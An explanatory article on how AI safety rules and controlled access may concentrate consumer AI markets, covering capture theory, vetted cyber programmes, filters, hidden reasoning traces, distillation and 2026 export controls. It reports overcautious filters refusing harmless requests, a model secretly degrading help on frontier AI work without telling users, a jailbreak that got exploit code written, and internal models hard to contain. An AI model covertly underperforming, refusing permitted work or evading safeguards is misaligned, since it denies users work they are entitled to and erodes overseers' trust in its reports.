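# AI safety rules, controlled access and market concentration in consumer AI

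## What is the worry about safety rules and access to AI?

AI safety rules are laws, regulations and company policies that aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many cover how a developer trains and tests a model, and others cover who may use it afterwards. A company may ask customers to prove who they are, or reserve its strongest model for organisations it has vetted. A government may require a licence or block a release. These are forms of controlled access, in which a company or government decides who may use a model, for what, and at what level of capability. Companies and governments both made contested decisions about access in 2026.

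The case for controlled access is that some AI abilities are dangerous if certain people can use them. A model that helps a security engineer find flaws in software can also help a criminal find them, and choosing who can use the model is one way to keep the benefit while reducing the danger. Critics can accept this and still worry that rules restricting access would also protect the companies that already lead the market, push consumers towards them, and let a few firms decide who benefits from advanced AI.

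### How people reach a model, and what they get

The argument mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many consumers use these models through the developer's own app, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Others use them through a product they already had, such as a phone or a search engine, often without choosing the model. Smaller companies also sell services, such as tutoring apps, that send each question to another firm's model through a programming interface and pass back the answer. Customers of a tutoring app like this depend on both companies, because the app stops working if the model's developer withdraws access, even if the app's own maker has done nothing wrong.

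Open-weight models remove that dependence. Their developers publish the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds), so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's continuing permission. Controlled access is hard to apply to these models, because a developer cannot check users or cut them off once the parameters are public. A rule that required checks on every user would in effect forbid open-weight release of any model it covered.

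"Access to AI reasoning" can mean being able to use a model to work through hard problems, or being able to see its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer. A provider can sell use of the model but hide the trace or show only a summary. Someone with a tax question mostly needs to use the model. The trace matters more to someone who wants to check how the model reached its answer, and to a rival developer, who could use it for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A provider may therefore have both commercial and safety reasons to hide the trace, and outsiders will have trouble telling which weighed more. This is rarely an issue with open-weight models, because whoever runs one can read everything it writes.

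### The argument in four claims

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Safety rules that control access raise the cost of offering advanced AI, or make firms get permission before they offer it.
2. Fewer firms therefore offer it.
3. Consumers move to the firms that remain.
4. Those firms control who gets AI reasoning, in both senses, and on what terms.

The claim about cost is the easiest to accept, since almost any rule costs something, but it supports the worry only if the cost weighs more on small or new firms than on large ones. This happens when compliance takes a fixed sum, such as the salary of a legal team, which a large firm can spread over more customers. It also happens when firms need permission from a body that newcomers find hard to satisfy. A rule that exempts small firms, or that they can meet cheaply, does not have this effect.

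For safety rules to reduce the number of providers, the burden of complying must also be large enough to drive some out of the market. Few firms can raise the computing power and capital needed to train a frontier model. If those requirements have already kept most firms out, safety rules may exclude few more. The rules seem more likely to drive out firms that don't train frontier models but host or adapt open-weight models, or build services on another firm's model.

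Customers who lose a provider can do without one, switch to a foreign one, or use an open-weight model already in circulation, which would be hard to recall under a later rule. The prediction that they will move to the large providers holds only if most of them find these alternatives worse or don't know about them.

Finally, providers control access only if a customer refused by one has no comparable alternative. Having few providers does not guarantee this, because three firms competing for subscribers may offer better terms than ten that are not competing. The claim of control is much stronger if the remaining providers all adopt similar restrictions, whether because the law requires it or because they assess the risks similarly, and if they don't have to explain refusals.

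An argument with this many steps can fail at any of them. If each claim were 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole chain would be about 41 per cent likely. The conclusion could still be true for other reasons. A few firms might come to control access to AI reasoning because of the cost of computing power, even without safety rules, and repealing such rules would then do little to reduce their control.

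Testing the middle of the chain takes a measure of concentration. The usual one is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* for mergers, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which scores 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. If one of the smaller firms closes and its customers move to the others in proportion to their size, the shares become 37.5, 37.5 and 25 per cent, and the index rises to about 3,438.

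The index depends on whether one counts apps or the models they run on. If all four firms were apps running on a single developer's model, the index would be 2,600 for the apps and 10,000 for the models, and one decision by that developer would affect every customer in the market.

### Regulatory capture

Some economists have long suspected that rules for an industry may end up serving it. George Stigler made the best-known statement of this view in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can compel people, which no company can, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power: cash subsidies, control over new rivals' entry, measures that hold back substitute products or encourage complementary ones, and price-fixing.

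Established firms often prefer control over entry to a cash subsidy, because they would have to share the subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion a year. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have suited the industry equally well, but existing refiners would have had to share it with new ones. He also pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such arrangements because each loses too little to have much reason to study them, while the firms have a great deal at stake.

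Stigler did not think the biggest firms always got their way. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent, because political bargaining gives small firms more weight than the market does. Some of his evidence for industry influence was also weak. He found that states allowed heavier lorries where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from lorries. He took this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, repeat a rival explanation. Thinly populated states would have long rail hauls and would also face less danger from heavy lorries, so a legislature that cared only about the public could have produced the same pattern.

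Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and later writers have used it loosely. In a 2006 review, Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished a broad sense, in which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, from a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. He also found that empirical evidence on capture was scarce. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. They define capture as regulation turning consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself", though they allow that a trade union or another special interest could also be responsible. Anyone alleging capture should therefore say what the public interest was, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry deliberately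 did something that plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. Showing that firms had a motive or that some of them gained is not enough to meet this test.

Some famous examples of regulatory capture do not meet the stricter test. One is the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which is usually explained as the result of established stations wanting to keep competitors off the air. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found essentially no evidence of capture, as Moss and Carpenter summarise in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

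Capture also comes in degrees. In Moss and Carpenter's simplest formula, capture is weak as long as a regulation's benefits exceed its costs plus the damage that capture does, and strong once they fall below that total. Suppose a safety law brings the public benefits worth 100 at a cost of 40. If lobbying removes 30 of the remaining 60, the law is worse than it should be but still worth having. The public does better with no law, or with a completely new one, only if capture removes more than 60. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare, so a finding that companies have skewed an AI rule in their favor would usually be a reason to repair it.

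The law professor Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that legislators ask large technology companies for advice because they know far less than the companies about how the products work. The companies then recommend standards that mirror their own internal practices, and rivals with less money or a different design will struggle to meet them. He objects to all technology-specific law and would rather have courts apply the general law of fraud, contract and injury. Nolan McCarty's work, which Moss and Carpenter also summarise, offers a reply to the point about expertise. In a complex field, even regulators who sincerely pursue the public interest will depend on the industry for information, and the results will tend to suit the industry. That may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

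### Bootleggers and Baptists

Rules that suit an industry often have sincere supporters as well. In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed federal agencies' proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators economics and to find companies grateful for the help. But many of the regulators already knew economics quite well, and some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of expensive rules.

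His explanation, which Yandle set out in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), is named after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, favour them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. Regulators are content too, because the laws are easy to administer. Yandle thought they generally prefer simple, uniform rules, which leave less room for mistakes and take less effort to enforce. That preference matters for small firms because uniform rules make no allowance for size.

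In AI, the Baptists would be the researchers and campaigners who fear a catastrophe, and the bootlegger would be a leading developer that can afford an expensive rule more easily than its challengers can. The same company may well employ people with each motive. The theory explains how a rule gets enough support to pass, but not whether the rule is good. Sunday closing might reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profit from it. Carrigan and Coglianese similarly criticize Stigler for assuming, without establishing it, that private and public interests conflict. If a bootlegger supports an AI rule, that is a reason to ask whether a cheaper rule would protect the public equally well.

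### Capture and entrenchment

Entrenchment means that today's leading firms become harder to displace, whether or not anyone intended it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the ordinary risks of badly designed rules, along with lost innovation and excessive compliance costs. Entrenchment often accompanies capture, but either can occur alone.

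California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 is close to an example of entrenchment without bad faith. In an assessment of the regulations published in 2019, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Dickinson argues that such costs would lead some of them to leave the market or drop services. He does not claim that anyone acted in bad faith, and he grants that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights over their personal data. Industry lobbyists did soften the text, so the example is not a pure one, but compliance costs would have fallen harder on small firms even without lobbying.

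Regulatory capture can occur without entrenching incumbents. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the national banks and federal savings institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss consider this a plausible case of "corrosive capture", in which an industry gets regulation weakened, but they stress that a plausible case is far from proof. The rulings removed a duty without making it harder to compete, since a new national bank would presumably have received the same relief.

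Moss and Carpenter think this corrosive kind is probably now much more common than the kind that worried Stigler, which builds barriers to entry. An AI law could go wrong in the same way if it dropped a testing duty that every developer disliked, and the market would stay as open to newcomers as before. Evidence that AI companies lobby therefore gives the four-claim argument little support until we know whether they asked for stricter or looser rules.

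## How do AI companies decide who may use their models and see the reasoning?

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the approach behind most of today's controls. Under structured access, a developer keeps its model on its own servers and lets people use it remotely instead of giving them copies. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, the developer has to restrict what people do with the model and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are easier in the cloud, where the company can inspect each request, tighten a filter quickly or close an account.

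This arrangement works equally well against criminals and competitors, so we can infer little about a company's motive from the mechanism alone. Useful evidence includes whom the company turns away and whether it accepts the same limit itself or loses money by imposing it.

### Vetted customers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. In June it added about 150 organisations and reported in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*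 (2026) that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

The safety case for selective access is that defenders get time to repair their software before attackers have a similar tool, but there is also a commercial case. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from their models' hacking abilities while keeping those abilities from criminals. Anthropic included Google, which develops competing models, but Google is also a major investor in Anthropic, so its inclusion is weak evidence of neutrality.

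Anthropic has since published criteria for admission. In October it moved Glasswing's members into an expanded three-tier scheme, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who may apply | Examples of permitted work | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis | No default limit | Two days |
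| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on power grids and similar systems | 25 | None |

Individuals must have a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply a registration number and confirm that they have certain security controls. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent client work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier.

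These checks serve a safety purpose, because a criminal can register a company in a day, but they also make it slightly harder for a new testing firm to enter the market. The rules on selling services to others may matter more. Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems, and each product or service for customers needs a separate approval. A firm can sell finished work, or a defensive product whose customers never direct the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

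Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. It therefore sets the terms for firms that may compete with it. Unvetted customers prompting a hacking model would be a real danger, so safety could be the only reason for the rule. To find out, one would want to know whether Claude Security's customers face the same limits as other firms' customers, and whether Anthropic rejects competing security firms more often than banks or hospitals.

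CyberScoop reported that OpenAI announced a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, before Glasswing and then expanded it to thousands of individuals and organisations. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of its current programme, Daybreak: Blue, which relaxes the safeguards on its general models, and Red, which adds models trained for security work. Applicants verify their identity, sign legal attestations and accept monitoring.

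A user's access tier can greatly affect which requests a model will carry out. OpenAI measured how often its models would complete advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, completed 1.5 per cent of them with the ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0 per cent. OpenAI chose these requests because they are hazardous, so a defender doing routine work would notice a much smaller difference. But for a specialist in finding exploits, the model's usefulness depends largely on whether OpenAI grants Red access.

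According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, security firms that join as partners can use the models on behalf of clients, but the clients do not get direct access. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others. The subsidy protects organisations that might not be able to pay and gets them used to OpenAI's tools. The terms OpenAI offers them when the subsidy ends will be better evidence of its priorities than the subsidy itself.

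### Filters that refuse or downgrade a request

Vetting everyone would be impractical for a consumer product, so companies filter requests instead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same trained parameters as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but with extra classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which contains test results and safety disclosures for both models, lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts among the classifiers' targets. When a classifier in the Claude app finds such a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the app notifies the user. Developers who use the programming interface get a refusal with a reason by default, but they can arrange for the weaker model to answer instead.

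Anthropic set the filters cautiously, and they caught many harmless requests. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that its writer asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch and got the weaker model. In Anthropic's own tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of ordinary programming and command-line tasks, safety refusals interrupted 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's attempts, which Opus 4.8 then finished. Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent overall, against 88.0 for Mythos 5 and 82.7 for Opus 4.8 alone. Paying customers doing this kind of work therefore lost more than half of the new model's advantage over Opus 4.8.

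These losses make a purely commercial explanation less likely, because a company that only wanted revenue would have chosen looser filters. Anthropic also required customers to let it store their prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of Fable 5 for that reason, according to a report in The Verge cited in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology that could help someone make a weapon. A safety filter should become more precise in this way as its makers learn, though the change also pleased customers.

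Some observers still suspect that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos are marketing. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson expressed sympathy for cynics who call the warnings scaremongering, since the company released a version of Mythos only two months after declaring the model too dangerous for the public. The quick release is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because Anthropic had already said in April that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, and that it would try those safeguards on a less capable model first. The warning and the release are consistent if the filters work, and Anthropic reported that outsiders and its own staff found the cybersecurity filters extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

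### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Fable 5 also had limits on helping with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing the chips they run on. Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the 319-page system card that the model would deliberately give weaker help with this work and that users would not be told.

According to the original policy text, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) copied on 10 June, Anthropic would make some of Fable 5's answers worse by altering the prompt or interfering with the model itself. It could use steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it runs, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains a small number of parameters. News reports disagree about how the policy worked. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described Fable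 5 as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, but the original text states that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

The company said it imposed the limits because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It added that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that building the restriction into the product would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, read the limits as an attempt to keep out Chinese laboratories, but the fiercest complaints came from Western researchers.

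In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open-weight models, called the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic had not treated AI research the same way. He called a model that secretly becomes less capable "categorically misaligned" and said he could no longer trust it in his own field. He saw the hidden limits as a way to entrench the company's lead.

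Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, worried about how the decision would affect others' trust in safety claims. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes him as saying that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Ball was saying that the policy made this argument more credible, which is a narrower claim than saying it is true.

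In posts that Willison reproduced, Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic's reasoning called for the opposite policy. He wrote that if a company believes AI should not accelerate its own development, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everybody else have it. He said Anthropic's policy had instead advanced the frontier and widened the imbalance of power. He added that he did not himself want to slow AI down.

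A rival could use the leading model to build a better one, so Howard's rule would not stop the frontier from advancing "by definition", as he thought it would. His point about consistency is stronger. Anthropic would answer that it takes more care than its rivals, but it made that judgment itself, and the limits applied to everyone else however careful they were. In the same system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and had not doubled the pace of the company's AI progress. This makes the danger look less urgent, although a smaller acceleration could still worry the company.

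Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," it told WIRED. Willison reproduced the statement alongside a longer explanation from the company. Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take time to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, while it could aim invisible ones more narrowly and release them quickly with few false alarms. So the launch schedule partly explains why the safeguards were invisible. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier.

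Anthropic kept the limits, but a flagged request now goes to Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice. This makes the limits more transparent and probably more intrusive. In the discussion below *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one reader reported a downgrade while checking the mathematics of a published machine-learning paper, and said the answer was good enough that only the notice revealed the switch. Lambert welcomed the change but thought it had not restored trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to abandon the whole category of refusals.

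Safety and commercial motives would lead to almost the same rule here, since a developer that might build a dangerous model might also build a competing one. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic called the limits "competitive use safeguards". The clearest sign of a safety motive would be an exemption for developers who can show that their safeguards are as good as Anthropic's. The company already runs verification programmes for security professionals and life scientists, so it knows how to operate one.

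### Rivals as customers

Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, and OpenAI has comparable restrictions. These are commercial terms because they cover harmless rivals as well as dangerous ones, though they can sometimes have a safety benefit. A safety term would instead forbid people from training models that lack certain protections.

Companies can also refuse to supply a rival without accusing it of breaking any terms. In June 2025 Windsurf, whose programming tool let customers use Claude, announced that Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TechCrunch that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that computing power was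 scarce and that Anthropic wanted to keep it for lasting customers.

Kaplan did not cite safety. The sale to OpenAI then collapsed, and in July Cognition bought Windsurf and announced that the tool had full access to the latest Claude models again. The timing suggests that rivalry mattered more than any shortage of computing power. During the interruption, Windsurf's customers could still use Claude by paying Anthropic directly and connecting their own accounts. This is a small example of what the critics predict will happen when a provider cuts off an intermediary and some of the intermediary's customers go to the provider.

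### Why companies hide reasoning traces

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning trace but withheld the full text. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, justified this partly on safety grounds. OpenAI wanted to monitor the trace for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating a user. This required the model to be free to write what it was "thinking", so OpenAI could not train it to keep the trace polite or compliant with company policy. But OpenAI did not want to show users a trace without those constraints. It also listed the user's experience and "competitive advantage" among its reasons.

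Other companies also began restricting access to reasoning traces. Anthropic showed full traces for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then switched to summaries of the longer ones with Claude 4 in May. Google replaced the raw traces of its Gemini models with summaries the same month. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had published the full traces of its R1 model, along with the model's parameters. American developers were still guarding their traces in mid-2026, and Lambert assumed in his essay on Fable 5 that the leading laboratories were working very hard to stop people from tricking models into revealing them.

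A company that displays its traces gives rivals some of its most useful training material. Rivals want the traces for distillation because a model trained on them can learn the steps that lead to a right answer instead of discovering them by trial and error. DeepSeek compared the two methods in its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025), starting from the same 32-billion-parameter model each time. The model solved 47.0 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition after training by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, and 72.6 per cent after training on examples generated with R1, DeepSeek's own model.

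A summary of a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for the full text when checking an answer, because it may leave out the step that went wrong. The full text does not always help much either. Anthropic found that the reasoning of Mythos 5 was denser, used more jargon and was harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

OpenAI's monitoring argument explains why a company should read the traces and avoid polishing them, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold them from researchers who could help with the monitoring. When Anthropic introduced summaries for Claude 4, it invited customers who needed the raw text to contact its sales department. This suggests that Anthropic thought the traces were safe enough for some people to read and was mainly concerned with who those people were. A provider could give independent safety researchers full traces under a promise not to train on them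 and still keep nearly all its commercial protection, and it would be hard to explain a refusal to do so by safety concerns.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation became a diplomatic problem in 2026. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to a November 2026 Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

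They had a point, because developers everywhere use distillation and it is not in itself illegal. The American companies base their complaint largely on their own terms of service. Accounts also differ on how much Chinese developers gained from distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

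Lambert doubted that the public had enough facts to judge. He thought American companies deserved little sympathy when a Chinese company pays for ordinary answers and trains on them, but he distinguished this from using tricks to extract hidden reasoning traces. He guessed that the tricks are hard to prevent because reasoning models have a deep tendency to write out their reasoning, and removing that tendency would make them much less intelligent. If so, companies are accepting some leakage to keep selling a better product. He asked Anthropic to publish enough for others to test this hypothesis.

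The safety argument against distillation is reasonable. Structured access fails if a customer can copy a model's dangerous abilities into another model that has no filters, perhaps permanently if the customer publishes the copy's parameters. But the argument depends on which abilities are copied. A model distilled on mathematics and programming exercises may compete with the original without becoming any better at designing a pathogen. To show that distillation is mainly a safety problem, the companies or the agencies would need to test the copied models for dangerous abilities and show that these came from the American models. Counting suspicious accounts or pointing to lost sales would only show that copying happened and that it cost the companies money.

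### Models that companies keep to themselves

A company can also delay a model's release or decide not to release it. OpenAI delayed its Astra model after it reached a critical level of hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026). In September, OpenAI shelved a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

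Delays like these are expensive when rivals release new models every few weeks, so they are fairly good evidence that a company takes the danger seriously. They are weaker evidence if the company keeps using the model itself. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Staff were reportedly debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

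Howard's objection to the Fable 5 limits applies more strongly when a developer keeps its best model private. The developer gives up the income from selling the model but can still use it to design the next one, while competitors and independent researchers can't use it at all. If safety is the reason, the company should also restrict its own staff's use of the model, especially for AI research, and let outsiders verify the restrictions. Anthropic conceded part of this in its response to the Axios report, saying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

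## What happens when a government decides who gets access?

Until June 2026, American developers mostly decided for themselves who got access to their models. The federal government then intervened twice in ten days. It first asked for early access to new models, then barred foreigners from two of them.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and it was published three days later in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its duties fall on government agencies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and electronic intelligence, decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners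 get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

An earlier, more demanding draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for the review, which industry representatives said would slow down releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. On 21 May, Trump postponed signing a broader version, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

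The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. But the government had already shown that it could act without a developer's consent.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release before the company launched the two models on 9 June (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters report in Dawn, 2026).

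At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to export either model or to give access to any foreign national, including those inside the United States and its own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

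Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, but he gave Anthropic no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had told it only verbally about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The source turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

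Anthropic objected that this was routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. Every model the company tried, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all frontier releases. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

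The comparison with weaker models shows that this jailbreak gave attackers little, but it provides less evidence about what the next one might give them. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities, so an official could reasonably worry more about a small flaw in those safeguards than about the same behaviour in a weaker model. That might justify urgent tests or a brief suspension of Fable 5, but it doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had permission to use those abilities.

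On 26 June, Lutnick partly relented and let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex to his new letter, and to their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the controls still applied to everyone else. Commerce lifted them entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that good, the classifier probably added little safety. Anthropic's other commitments may matter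 more. It promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department acted under export law, which normally concerns goods and technology that leave the country. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this rule covers a hosted model. Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the model's parameters or source code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

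Commerce could reply that foreign developers can use the answers for distillation, so access amounts to a slow release of the technology. The essay compares this with ordinary software, where export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also notes that Lutnick justified barring foreigners of every nationality by citing a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries.

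The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal authority plausible, though he found the facts unclear. Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. If Commerce's interpretation is right, the department can cut foreigners off from any hosted American model by sending a letter. It would have much less power over open-weight models already in circulation.

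### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

On 14 July the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the June order had called for. The programme collects reports from government and industry, checks them and decides which flaws need fixing first. The announcement did not mention approving anyone's access to a model.

Three days later, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the restricted models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relayed CNBC's report, Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit approval for the partner lists of Project Glasswing and Daybreak. One of the sources said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these approvals. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals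 for AI releases" and that companies took part voluntarily.

CNBC's sources may have been right about the approvals but wrong about which programme handled them. The law firm K&L Gates explains in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that a separate part of the June order covers early access to models. Quartz (2026) described the same CNBC report as a plan still under way. The official's denial was narrower than it sounds, because approving a list of customers is different from approving a release. After the export controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to the rest of Glasswing's partners.

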